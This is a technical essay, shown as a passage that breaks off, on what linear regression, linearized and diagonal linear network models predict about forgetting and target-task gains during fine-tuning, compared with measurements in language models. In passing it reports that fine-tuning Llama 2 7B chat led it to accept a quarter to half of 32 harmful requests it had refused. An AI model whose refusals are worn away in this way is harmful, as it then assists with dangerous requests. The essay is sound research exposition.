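# What linear models of pretraining and fine-tuning predict about forgetting and target-task gains

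## What counts as a linear model of pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually train a large neural network in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large and varied body of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word in text from across the internet. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the network on a smaller, narrower set of data, such as computer code, worked mathematics problems or examples of an assistant following instructions. A foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. The division into pretraining and adaptation phases follows *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021).

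Fine-tuning usually improves a network's performance on the new task, but it can also damage what the network learned before. Researchers call this damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2023) traces the term to McCloskey and Cohen, who showed that neural networks trained on one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones. Safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, is itself a round of fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may weaken it. Nobody can calculate these effects from first principles for a network with billions of weights, so theorists study pretraining and fine-tuning in linear models, where the losses on the old and new tasks have exact formulas.

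### Two regression problems in sequence

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from the right answers. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step the computer finds the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

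$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k).$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights after $k$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

In the simplest linear model the prediction for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of its entries, $w^\top x$. Call the data used in pretraining the source task and the data used in fine-tuning the target task. Each has its own loss, the expected squared error on its own data:

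$$L_S(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(y - w^\top x)^2\big], \qquad L_T(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[(y - w^\top x)^2\big].$$

Write $w_S$ for the weights that minimize the source loss and $w_T$ for those that minimize the target loss. The only other ingredients are the two input covariances, in the notation of Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*:

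$$G = \mathbb{E}_S[x x^\top], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_T[x x^\top].$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $G$ is the average product of inputs $i$ and $j$. If source inputs vary a lot along some direction, $G$ is large in that direction, and an error in the weights along it raises the source-task loss a lot.

Even the best weights usually leave some error, because the answers contain noise. Excess risk is the part of the loss above that floor. Expanding the square around the minimum, where the gradient is zero and the linear term drops out, gives

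$$L_S(w) - L_S(w_S) = \tfrac12 (w - w_S)^\top G\,(w - w_S),$$

and the same formula holds for the target task with $w_T$ and $H$. So each loss is a bowl. The best weights fix where its bottom lies and the covariance fixes how steep it is in each direction.

Pretraining is descent in the source bowl, ending at some weights $w_0$. Fine-tuning starts from $w_0$ and descends in the target bowl for $t$ steps:

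$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta H (w_k - w_T), \qquad k = 0, \dots, t-1.$$

Neither $G$ nor $w_S$ appears in this rule. The source task affects fine-tuning only through the starting point, and whatever happens to the source loss on the way is a side effect. Two differences measure the outcome:

$$\text{forgetting} = L_S(w_t) - L_S(w_0), \qquad \text{target gain} = L_T(w_0) - L_T(w_t).$$

If pretraining ran to completion, then $w_0 = w_S$ and forgetting equals $\tfrac12 (w_t - w_S)^\top G (w_t - w_S)$, which cannot be negative. If pretraining stopped early, forgetting can be negative, since fine-tuning may reduce the pretraining loss further. Some papers instead measure how much better the fine-tuned weights do on the target task than weights trained on the target data alone. That advantage can be zero or negative even when the target gain as defined above is large.

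Papers differ in how they run the two stages. Wu and colleagues pass once through $M$ source examples and then once through $N$ target examples, with $N$ much smaller than $M$ and possibly zero. They update the weights after every single example (stochastic gradient descent) and halve the learning rate at intervals. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, instead run gradient descent to convergence on each task in turn. Their model is also overparameterized, meaning that it has more adjustable weights than training examples, so infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly. Gradient descent then ends at the particular solution nearest to its starting point. With the target examples stacked as rows of a matrix $X$ and the answers in a list $y$, that solution is

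$$\arg\min_w \|w - w_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Xw = y.$$

In this setting the pretrained weights go on influencing the result however long fine-tuning lasts.

Definitions of forgetting also vary a little, though less than the notation suggests. Wang and colleagues take the loss on each task at the end of the whole sequence, subtract the loss on that task just after training on it, and average the differences. For two tasks, this is the formula above. Evron and colleagues average the final squared error over all tasks seen so far. They subtract nothing because, in their setting, the error on a task is zero when training on it ends.

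The linear definition of forgetting has a direct counterpart in language models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures forgetting by the loss on a fixed validation set from the pretraining data, although for its one-billion-parameter model it reports a drop in benchmark scores instead. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares the losses of the base and fine-tuned models on tasks outside the fine-tuning distribution, a broader category than pretraining text. A benchmark score is further from the linear definition than either loss, since a model can become less confident in its correct answers without answering more questions incorrectly.

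### Covariate shift and model shift

Two tasks in this set-up can differ in $G$ and $H$, in $w_S$ and $w_T$, or in both. Covariate shift means that the inputs differ while the rule linking inputs to outputs stays the same. Evron and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car that engineers train in one country and then ship to another, where the landscape is different but the same things count as pedestrians.

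For example, suppose the price of a house depends on its floor area and its distance from a station, both measured as deviations from the average, and the correct weights are 3 and −2 in both the source and target data. In the source data, floor areas vary widely and distances hardly at all, so $G$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. In the target data, these two entries are swapped. Pretraining has learned the correct weight for area but left the weight for distance at 0. The excess risk is then $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 2^2 = 0.02$ on the source task and $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 2^2 = 2$ on the target task, a hundred times as much. A low source loss is therefore poor evidence that the weights are correct in directions where the source data barely vary.

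Under model shift, the source and target data follow different rules. For example, the houses could be the same, so that $G = H$, while buyers in the target data pay 4 per unit of area instead of 3. If pretraining reached $w_S$, fine-tuning all the way to $w_T$ lowers the target loss by $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1^2 = 0.5$ and raises the source loss by 0.5, and no choice of weights minimizes both losses. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021) measures model shift by the difference $\delta = w_S - w_T$. *TransFusion* (2024), which allows several source tasks at once, counts a source as informative when this difference is relatively small.

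Under pure covariate shift, $w_S = w_T$, so one set of weights suits both tasks. Any forgetting must then come from pretraining that stopped early, noise in the answers, or too few examples to determine every weight. Under model shift, some conflict between the tasks remains even with unlimited data and training. Safety training can involve either kind of shift. Fine-tuning data that applies the old rules to new subject matter corresponds to covariate shift, and data that changes the rule about which requests to refuse corresponds to model shift.

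The separation is less clear in practice because it assumes that the true rule is linear. Wu and colleagues assume that a single set of weights minimizes both losses. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) treats the case where the linear model is only an approximation, so the best weights depend on the distribution of inputs. For example, suppose the rule is $y = x^2$ and the model is a line through the origin. The best slope is about 1 if all source inputs lie near 1, and about 3 if all target inputs lie near 3, so $w_S$ and $w_T$ differ even though the rule is the same. When the model is too simple, a shift in inputs alone can therefore be mistaken for a shift in the rule. This can happen with language, which no linear model fits exactly.

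Many papers assume for convenience that $G$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) does so, and notes that recent work on high-dimensional regression often does too. Under this assumption, one can rotate the inputs to make both matrices diagonal, as in the house example, and the problem splits into separate one-dimensional ones. If the matrices don't share their eigenvectors, correcting one weight on the target task can disturb another that mattered for the source task.

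### Three models that share the name

Papers in this literature use "linear" for three models, which differ in what fine-tuning can change. A feature is a quantity computed from the input, which the model combines with other features to make its prediction.

**Linear regression** is the model described so far. Its features are fixed before training begins. They can be any functions of the input, and replacing $x$ with a fixed list of such functions leaves the formulas unchanged. Pretraining and fine-tuning change only the weight on each feature. The model can therefore represent the reuse, reweighting and overwriting of existing features, but not a network that learns a new feature in pretraining or changes one in fine-tuning.

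**A linearized network** starts from a real, nonlinear network $f(x;\theta)$ with pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and replaces it by its first-order expansion around those weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The output is linear in the weight change $\theta - \theta_0$, though it can be highly nonlinear in the input. Fine-tuning with squared error is then ordinary linear regression. The features are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which measure how strongly each weight of the pretrained network influences the output on input $x$. The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on the other. All the earlier formulas still apply, with $G$ and $H$ now the covariances of these features on source and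 target data.

In this model, pretraining determines the features and fine-tuning cannot change them. The model does not describe how pretraining arrived at $\theta_0$. The approximation is good only while the weights stay close to $\theta_0$. For example, take a network with two weights, $f = abx$, where $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ after pretraining. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to both weights, the linearized model gives a change in output of $0.3x$, and the true change is $0.31x$. If it adds 1 to both, the linearized model gives $3x$, and the true change is $4x$. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues say that linearized networks are unrealistic most notably because they do not learn features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) regularizes fine-tuning to bring about the linear regime, and cites earlier work in which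 language models did not always stay in that regime on their own.

**Deep linear networks** go the other way. They keep the layers of a neural network and drop the nonlinear functions between them, so that $f(x) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1 x$ for matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$. The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so such a network cannot compute anything that linear regression could not. What changes is how it learns. The diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own pair of multiplied weights, shows this most clearly:

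$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i b_i x_i.$$

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set its equations of motion beside those of plain regression. With independent inputs of mean zero, very small steps and $w_{T,i}$ as the correct weight for input $i$, a plain regression weight $w_i$ moves at a rate proportional to its distance from the answer:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]\,(w_i - w_{T,i}).$$

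In the diagonal network the effective weight is the product $\beta_i = a_i b_i$. Combining the equations for the two layers gives

$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]\,(\beta_i - w_{T,i}).$$

The additional factor $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ is why theorists of fine-tuning care about this model. Suppose pretraining left $a_i = b_i = 1$ for one input and $a_j = b_j = 0.1$ for another. If the two inputs have equal variance and their effective weights are equally far from the correct values, the first weight moves a hundred times as fast. Pretraining therefore sets the initial learning speeds as well as the initial prediction, and fine-tuning changes those speeds as it goes. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) describes the resulting preference for solutions that use few inputs as a linear analogue of feature learning, which the plain linear models in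 earlier work on fine-tuning do not capture. The analogy is limited because a diagonal network can strengthen or silence inputs it already has but cannot combine them into a new feature. A deep linear network with full matrices can form new combinations, but only as weighted sums of the inputs.

Even within diagonal networks, papers differ in what they carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) starts fine-tuning from a nonzero pretrained prediction but does not model the pretraining that produced it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) models both stages. Between them, it keeps what pretraining left in the hidden layer, resets the output layer to a fixed size and makes the network's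 output zero at the start of fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to study which features carry over to a target task, but it reveals little about forgetting because the reset erases the source-task prediction before the first fine-tuning step.

### Why theorists use them, and what would count as success

Linear models are appealing partly because they give exact answers. A formula shows where each quantity enters, and a theorist can change one cause while holding the rest fixed. In a real network, a measured rise in source loss mixes the effects of the learning rate, the data, the optimizer and the architecture. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a linear classifier to examine whether copying a teacher's style can by itself cause forgetting, even when every demonstration is correct. Its tasks share one rule for the correct meaning of an answer but differ in their inputs and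 in the style the teacher prefers. The effect of style would be hard to isolate this clearly in a language model, which receives style and content together.

Evron and colleagues think it necessary to understand the worst case in linear regression before moving to more complex models. They add that any result for linear regression also applies to a deep network in the regime where its linearization holds. Nam and colleagues make a similar case for layered linear models, arguing that if a phenomenon appears with the nonlinear functions removed, it does not need them. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the phenomenon. A language model may produce the same curve for another reason, and Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may require nonlinearity.

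A linear model can "capture the phenomenon" in at least three senses, which differ in how closely the model must agree with measurements. The weakest is agreement in **direction**, where the model gets the sign of an effect right, for instance that raising the learning rate increases forgetting. Such agreement is useful but weak evidence for the model, since rival explanations often predict the same sign. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* mentions two explanations of why longer pretraining might increase later forgetting, one based on the network's limited capacity and one on how the optimizer moves. Both predict an increase, so observing one doesn't show which explanation is right.

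**Dependence** is a stricter standard. The model must correctly predict the shape of the relation between two variables, such as whether forgetting grows in proportion to the number of steps or to its square, whether it levels off, and which quantities don't affect it. A theorist may still fit a constant or two to the data, but a model with the wrong mechanism will usually produce the wrong curve under some conditions.

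**Size** is the hardest of the three. It requires measuring the ingredients ($G$, $H$, the starting weights, the learning rate) and computing the rise in loss before running the fine-tuning, with no parameters left to adjust. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and to be explicit about where it breaks down. For language models, the first obstacle is the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct next word rather than a squared error. Near a minimum, one can approximate any smooth loss by a quadratic, with its matrix of second derivatives replacing $G$, but that matrix has as many rows as the network has weights, and the approximation gets worse as fine-tuning moves the weights further from the minimum. Predicting how much safety training a given fine-tuning run will remove requires agreement in size,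 though direction may be enough to choose which of two learning rates will remove less.

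## How forgetting and target gains grow with the number of fine-tuning steps

Longer fine-tuning moves a linear model's weights closer to the best weights for the target task and usually further from the best weights for the source task. When pretraining has reached the source optimum, the first fine-tuning steps lower the target loss a lot and barely raise the source loss. Later steps lower the target loss only a little more but can cause most of the forgetting.

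### The exact time course

Suppose that fine-tuning starts at $w_0 = w_S$ and that target data are unlimited, so each step follows the true gradient of the target loss. Subtracting $w_T$ from both sides of the fine-tuning rule gives

$$w_{k+1} - w_T = (I - \eta H)(w_k - w_T).$$

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to $w_T$ by the same matrix, so after $t$ steps

$$w_t - w_T = (I - \eta H)^t (w_S - w_T).$$

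*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) derives this path as the baseline for a method that gives more weight to target examples the pretrained model already does well on.

Now assume that $G$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors, and call their eigenvalues $\mu_i$ for the source and $\lambda_i$ for the target. Let $\delta = w_T - w_S$ be the gap between the two optima. In direction $i$, the share of the gap that remains after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$. Putting this into the formulas for the two losses gives

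$$\text{target excess risk} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,\delta_i^2,$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \tfrac12 \sum_i \mu_i \big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\big)^2\,\delta_i^2.$$

The target loss depends on how much of each gap remains, and the source loss depends on how much of it fine-tuning has closed. The target eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ appears in both formulas because it sets how fast the gap closes. The source eigenvalue $\mu_i$ only determines how much a given weight change raises the source loss. If the target inputs never vary in some direction, $\lambda_i$ is zero, so the weight in that direction never changes and fine-tuning causes no forgetting there.

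In this model, if $\eta\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 in every direction, the target excess risk falls towards zero with more fine-tuning steps, and forgetting rises towards, but never exceeds, $\tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i\delta_i^2$, the source excess risk at $w_T$.

For the first few steps, $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ is close to $1-\eta\lambda_i t$, and the formulas simplify to

$$\text{target gain} \approx \eta t \sum_i \lambda_i^2\delta_i^2, \qquad \text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\eta^2t^2 \sum_i \mu_i\lambda_i^2\delta_i^2.$$

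Early in fine-tuning, doubling the number of steps $t$ doubles the target gain and quadruples the forgetting. The distance the weights move grows in proportion to $t$. The target loss has a nonzero slope at the starting weights, so it falls in proportion to that distance. The source loss starts at its minimum, where the slope is zero, so it rises in proportion to the distance squared.

This result holds for any $G$ and $H$, even if they don't share eigenvectors. The gain is about $\eta t\,\|g\|^2$ and the forgetting about $\tfrac12(\eta t)^2\, g^\top G g$, where $g = H\delta$ is the negative of the target gradient at $w_S$. But in the direction where the target loss curves most sharply, the approximation holds only while $t$ is well below $1/(\eta\lambda_i)$, which may be a handful of steps.

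When $\eta\lambda_i$ is small, $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ is close to $e^{-\lambda_i\eta t}$ for any number of steps, so the learning rate and the step count matter only through their product. If the learning rate changes during the run, only its sum over all steps matters.

### Why the late steps cost most

In an example with two directions, let $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = (1, 0.1)$, $\mu = (0.1, 1)$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$. The target inputs vary mostly along direction 1 and the source inputs mostly along direction 2. Before fine-tuning, the target excess risk is $\tfrac12(1 + 0.1) = 0.55$. Forgetting eventually reaches $\tfrac12(0.1 + 1) = 0.55$. Each step closes 10% of the remaining gap in direction 1 and 1% of it in direction 2.

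| Fine-tuning steps | Share of the full target gain | Share of the full forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 32% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 46% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 91% |

Over the first 10 steps, source loss rises by about 0.06 units for each unit of target loss removed. This ratio is 2.4 from step 11 to step 100 and 38 from step 101 to step 300.

Part of this increase would occur in any single direction. Let $r_i$ be the share of the gap that remains. Differentiating the two formulas gives the price of a little more target gain:

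$$\frac{d(\text{forgetting}_i)}{d(\text{gain}_i)} = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}\cdot\frac{1-r_i}{r_i}.$$

The increase in source loss for each further unit of reduction in target loss is zero at the start and equals $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ when the weight is halfway to its target value. It grows without limit as the weight nears that value, because the target loss is then almost flat and the source loss is at its steepest along the path.

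The rest of the increase comes from the choice of covariances. The ratio $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ is 0.1 in the fast direction and 10 in the slow one, so the late steps move the weights almost entirely in the direction the source task is most sensitive to. If the source had the same covariance as the target, 39% of the forgetting would occur in the first 10 steps and 95% in the first 100. The late steps would still cause more forgetting per unit of gain than the early ones, but the difference would be much smaller.

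A late step need not cause more forgetting than an early one, but it improves the target task much less, so it causes more forgetting per unit of target gain. In the example, step 9 raises the source loss by 0.0033 and step 69 raises it by 0.0025. But step 9 lowers the target loss by 0.018, about seventy times as much as step 69. This is a reason to stop early even with perfect target data, and overfitting is another when the data are limited and noisy.

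Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, reach a result that seems to point the other way. They prove that, under certain boundedness and smoothness conditions, the forgetting in one small step of a neural network is at most about a constant times $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the current fine-tuning loss. At a constant learning rate, this limit is highest at the start. It is only an upper limit, however, and they do not claim that it is tight. To first order, a fine-tuning step changes the source loss by

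$$-\eta\,\nabla L_S(w)^\top \nabla L_T(w).$$

The proof replaces the source gradient with a constant and tracks only the target gradient, which shrinks as fine-tuning proceeds. The source gradient is zero at $w_S$, so the linear model has almost no forgetting there, even though the limit is highest at that point.

Prashant and colleagues report results that are harder to reconcile with the linear model. Their adaptive schedule lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Standard fine-tuning reached 83.5% accuracy on the new facts and lost an average of 9.6 points on four general benchmarks. The adaptive schedule reached 83.3% and gained 0.1 points on the benchmarks. In the linear model with small steps, only the sum of the learning rates matters, so the schedule would make no difference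 at a given target loss. Early steps at the full learning rate therefore seem to cause forgetting that the linear model leaves out.

### When forgetting does not rise steadily

The steady rise in source loss in the example depends on shared eigenvectors, a moderate learning rate and completed pretraining. Without these conditions, the source loss can fall during fine-tuning, either because the source and target gradients point in broadly the same direction for part of the run or because a step overshoots.

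Without shared eigenvectors, forgetting can rise and then fall. Suppose that two inputs of variance 1 have a correlation of −0.9 in the source data. Because one is usually high when the other is low, equal errors in their two weights nearly cancel in the prediction. With $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ as in the example, forgetting is now $\tfrac12(a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)$, where $a = 1 - 0.9^t$ and $b = 1 - 0.99^t$ are the distances the two weights have moved. The first weight moves much faster than the second, and forgetting peaks at 0.27 around step 27. As the second weight catches up, the errors begin to cancel, and forgetting falls to 0.13 by step 100 and eventually to 0.1. Stopping at step 27 would therefore harm the source task more than continuing to fine-tune.

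A high learning rate can make forgetting rise and fall repeatedly even when the eigenvectors are shared. If $\eta\lambda_i$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the target value, though the weights still converge. Sanyal and colleagues consider a case where the target covariance has eigenvalues $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$ and the learning rate corresponds to $\eta = 1$. Each step multiplies the remaining gap by $-\rho$ in one direction and by $\rho$ in the other. With $\rho = 0.8$, a gap of length 1 split equally between the two directions, and source inputs that vary equally in all directions, forgetting is 0.82 after one step, 0.06 after two and 0.63 after three, and eventually settles at 0.5.

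Unfinished pretraining matters most for language models, since developers stop pretraining long before the loss reaches its minimum. Let $\varepsilon = w_0 - w_S$ be the error that pretraining left behind. With shared eigenvectors, and with $r_i = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ as before,

$$\text{forgetting} = \tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i\Big[\big((1-r_i)\,\delta_i + r_i\,\varepsilon_i\big)^2 - \varepsilon_i^2\Big].$$

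Under pure covariate shift, $\delta = 0$ and forgetting is negative throughout, because fine-tuning keeps moving the weights toward the optimum that both tasks share. Under model shift, the source loss can fall and then rise. Suppose house buyers pay 3 per unit of floor area in the source data and 3.5 in the target data, and pretraining has learned a weight of only 2. If floor area has variance 1, the source excess risk starts at 0.5, falls to zero when the weight reaches 3, and rises to 0.125 as the weight approaches 3.5, so forgetting is still negative at the end of fine-tuning.

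Unfinished pretraining also changes how forgetting starts. For small $t$ the formula gives

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \eta t \sum_i \mu_i\lambda_i\,\varepsilon_i(\delta_i - \varepsilon_i),$$

which grows like $t$ and can have either sign. The $t^2$ law therefore requires weights that sit at the bottom of the source loss, or close enough for the linear term to be negligible.

### Measurements in language models

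*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) was an early attempt to measure forgetting as a function of step count. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, Meta's 2023 assistant model, on either instruction-following examples or recent news articles. He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. Each run lasted 260 steps, and he excluded the first 50 from the analysis. He measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

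Kalajdzievski found that forgetting rose with the number of steps along a shifted power law, a power of the step count plus constants, with a further term for the number of trained weights. The rise slowed over time. By his fitted formulas, forgetting increased three to four times as much between steps 50 and 155 as it did over the next 105 steps. Forgetting was also nearly linear in the fine-tuning loss, with $R^2$ values of 0.945 on the instruction data and 0.974 on the news. For each unit drop in fine-tuning loss, forgetting rose by 1.73 units on the instruction data and 1.06 on the news. Fine-tuning also eroded safety training. Of 32 harmful requests that the original model refused, a model fine-tuned on the news accepted a quarter and one fine-tuned on the instruction data accepted half.

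The linear model predicts that, starting from $w_S$, forgetting should at first grow like the square of the target gain, and that each further unit of gain should then bring more forgetting than the last. This may conflict less with the straight-line fit than it seems to, because a quadratic start would be visible in the 50 omitted steps. The fitted formulas also imply that the fine-tuning loss fell by only about 0.1 over the remaining steps, and a gentle curve looks straight over so short a range. When Kalajdzievski applied the straight-line law beyond the original runs, to other fine-tuning methods and much larger numbers of trained weights, its $R^2$ dropped to 0.185, while the formula based on steps and trained weights kept an $R^2$ of 0.871.

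Later studies measure the loss on pretraining data directly, which is closer to the linear definition of forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned each for 12,000 steps on texts from one of twelve domains. In a typical run, the pretraining loss rose throughout, while the loss on new target text fell and then rose again as the model overfitted. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) assumes that longer training on new data increases forgetting, so it compares optimizers at the same fine-tuning loss. Here the linear model predicts the correct direction of change, which is the weakest of the three standards.

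The exceptions are better evidence for the model. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) tracked the pretraining loss at each step as models of 106 million to 1.7 billion weights moved from general web text to a more specialized collection. This loss sometimes rose continuously and sometimes rose and then fell, in some cases to below its starting value. They found that it ended below that value only when the model was inadequately pretrained or the shift between the two kinds of data was weak. To distinguish these cases, they check whether the starting loss is above or below the pretraining loss that a model trained only on the new data would eventually reach.

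The same test applies in the linear model. If the target data determine every weight, fine-tuning ends at $w_T$ regardless of its early course, so the final change in source loss is $L_S(w_T) - L_S(w_0)$. The linear model can also explain why the source loss rises before it declines. Fine-tuning can first raise the loss by moving quickly in a direction where the tasks conflict, then lower it by moving more slowly in a direction where pretraining was incomplete.

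#### The start of the curve

None of these measurements shows the predicted $t^2$ start. Wang and colleagues compare the measured source loss with the loss the same model would have had if pretraining had continued. They fit the difference with

$$\Delta L = B\big(1 - (1 + E s)^{-\beta}\big),$$

where $s$ is the learning rate summed over the steps so far and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. For small $s$ this is proportional to $s$. They compared only power-law and exponential forms, so the fit does not rule out a brief quadratic phase.

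The linear model also predicts a linear start when pretraining is unfinished. The initial slope is then proportional to the source gradient, so it should shrink as pretraining approaches its optimum. But Wang and colleagues found that the curves for $\Delta L$ nearly coincided whichever pretraining checkpoint fine-tuning started from. This missing dependence on the checkpoint is stronger evidence against the linear model than the missing $t^2$ phase, which could be over within a few steps.

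Bethune and colleagues found another effect that would hide a quadratic start. Their formula for the rise in pretraining loss includes a constant of 0.05 to 0.06 in every domain, which remains however little target data they use. They attribute it to the learning rate, which is very low at the end of pretraining and lets the weights settle. Fine-tuning at a higher rate undoes part of that settling, and would do so even on pretraining data. The exact formulas above contain no such term because they assume each step follows the true gradient. A linear model with random gradient errors would include one.

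#### The later course

With only two directions, the linear model predicts that forgetting approaches its ceiling exponentially. Wang and colleagues found that a power law fits better. A linear model with many directions can produce one. Suppose $\lambda_i$ falls off like $i^{-a}$ and $\mu_i\delta_i^2$ like $i^{-b}$, with $b$ greater than 1. By the time the summed learning rate has reached $s$, fine-tuning has closed most of the gap in every direction where $\lambda_i s$ exceeds 1, which means up to about direction $s^{1/a}$. The forgetting still to come is the sum over the remaining directions, and it shrinks like

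$$s^{-(b-1)/a}.$$

Some evidence supports this kind of spectrum. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) estimates how quickly the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel fall off in a pretrained language model. The fitted decay rates were between 0.51 and 0.62 on six text tasks, with 100 examples from each. These rates constrain $a$ but not $b$, which also depends on the gap between the tasks. With $b$ free, the linear model can reproduce many different power laws, so a good fit to one curve is only weak evidence for the model.

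Bethune and colleagues stopped each fine-tuning run when the loss on new target text was lowest. They found that forgetting was a constant plus a term that grew as a power of the number of distinct target tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent ranged from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for a collection of books, so ten times as much target data multiplied that term by between 1.3 and 3. Runs with more data also took more steps before they began to overfit, so the exponents reflect both the amount of data and the length of fine-tuning.

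The linear model predicts that training progress depends on the summed learning rate. This prediction leaves less room for adjusting the model to fit the data, and the evidence supports it, at least for small steps. Wang and colleagues used one equation to describe runs with different learning-rate schedules by replacing the step count with the summed learning rate, although they needed a separate term for the drop in loss when the rate falls. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the product of the two stayed constant.

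The agreement with the linear model does not last through very long runs. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, as in the linear model. They lost the ability to interpret those rules in the preceding text only after orders of magnitude more steps, a number proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

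Luo and colleagues attribute the second timescale to noise. Their optimizer, Adam, makes each update roughly $\eta$ in size. Updates that all point the same way move a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while updates with random signs move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To test this explanation, they altered the loss so that it no longer pushed against rules the model had already stopped using. The internal representations of those rules still decayed on the same schedule, so continued pressure from the target task was not the cause. Similarly, a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone stopped generating French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only afterwards.

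When the source loss is quadratic, random movement of size $\eta\sqrt{t}$ adds forgetting in proportion to $\eta^2 t$. This forgetting does not level off at the source loss of $w_T$, and it keeps growing after target gains stop. Late steps in a real network can therefore cause even more forgetting per unit of target gain than the exact formulas suggest.

None of these studies tests the linear model by the standard of size. Bethune and colleagues come closest to predicting forgetting in advance. They fitted their formula to models of up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million target tokens, then predicted, with an average error of 0.83%, the pretraining loss of larger models fine-tuned on more data. That error is a percentage of the whole loss, and it would be larger as a percentage of the rise in loss alone. The formula's constants also come from earlier fine-tuning runs in the same domain,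 which the standard of size rules out.

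## When pretraining improves the target task

The formulas in the previous section assume unlimited target data. With unlimited data and target inputs that vary in every direction, fine-tuning ends at $w_T$ from any starting point, and pretraining only reduces how far the weights have to move. With few target examples, the starting point also affects where fine-tuning ends. The relevant measure is then how much pretraining improves on training with the target examples alone.

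### Covariate shift with limited data

Wu and colleagues make this comparison for covariate shift, using a single pass through $M$ source examples and then $N$ target examples. Training starts from zero, and $w^*$ denotes the weights that are best for both tasks. The final target excess risk consists of bias from the part of $w^*$ that training has not yet learned and variance from fitting noise in the labels.

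Suppose that $G$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ as before. If pretraining leaves a share $q_i$ of the gap in direction $i$, and fine-tuning leaves a share $r_i$ of what remains, the main bias term is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i^2\, r_i^2\, (w^*_i)^2.$$

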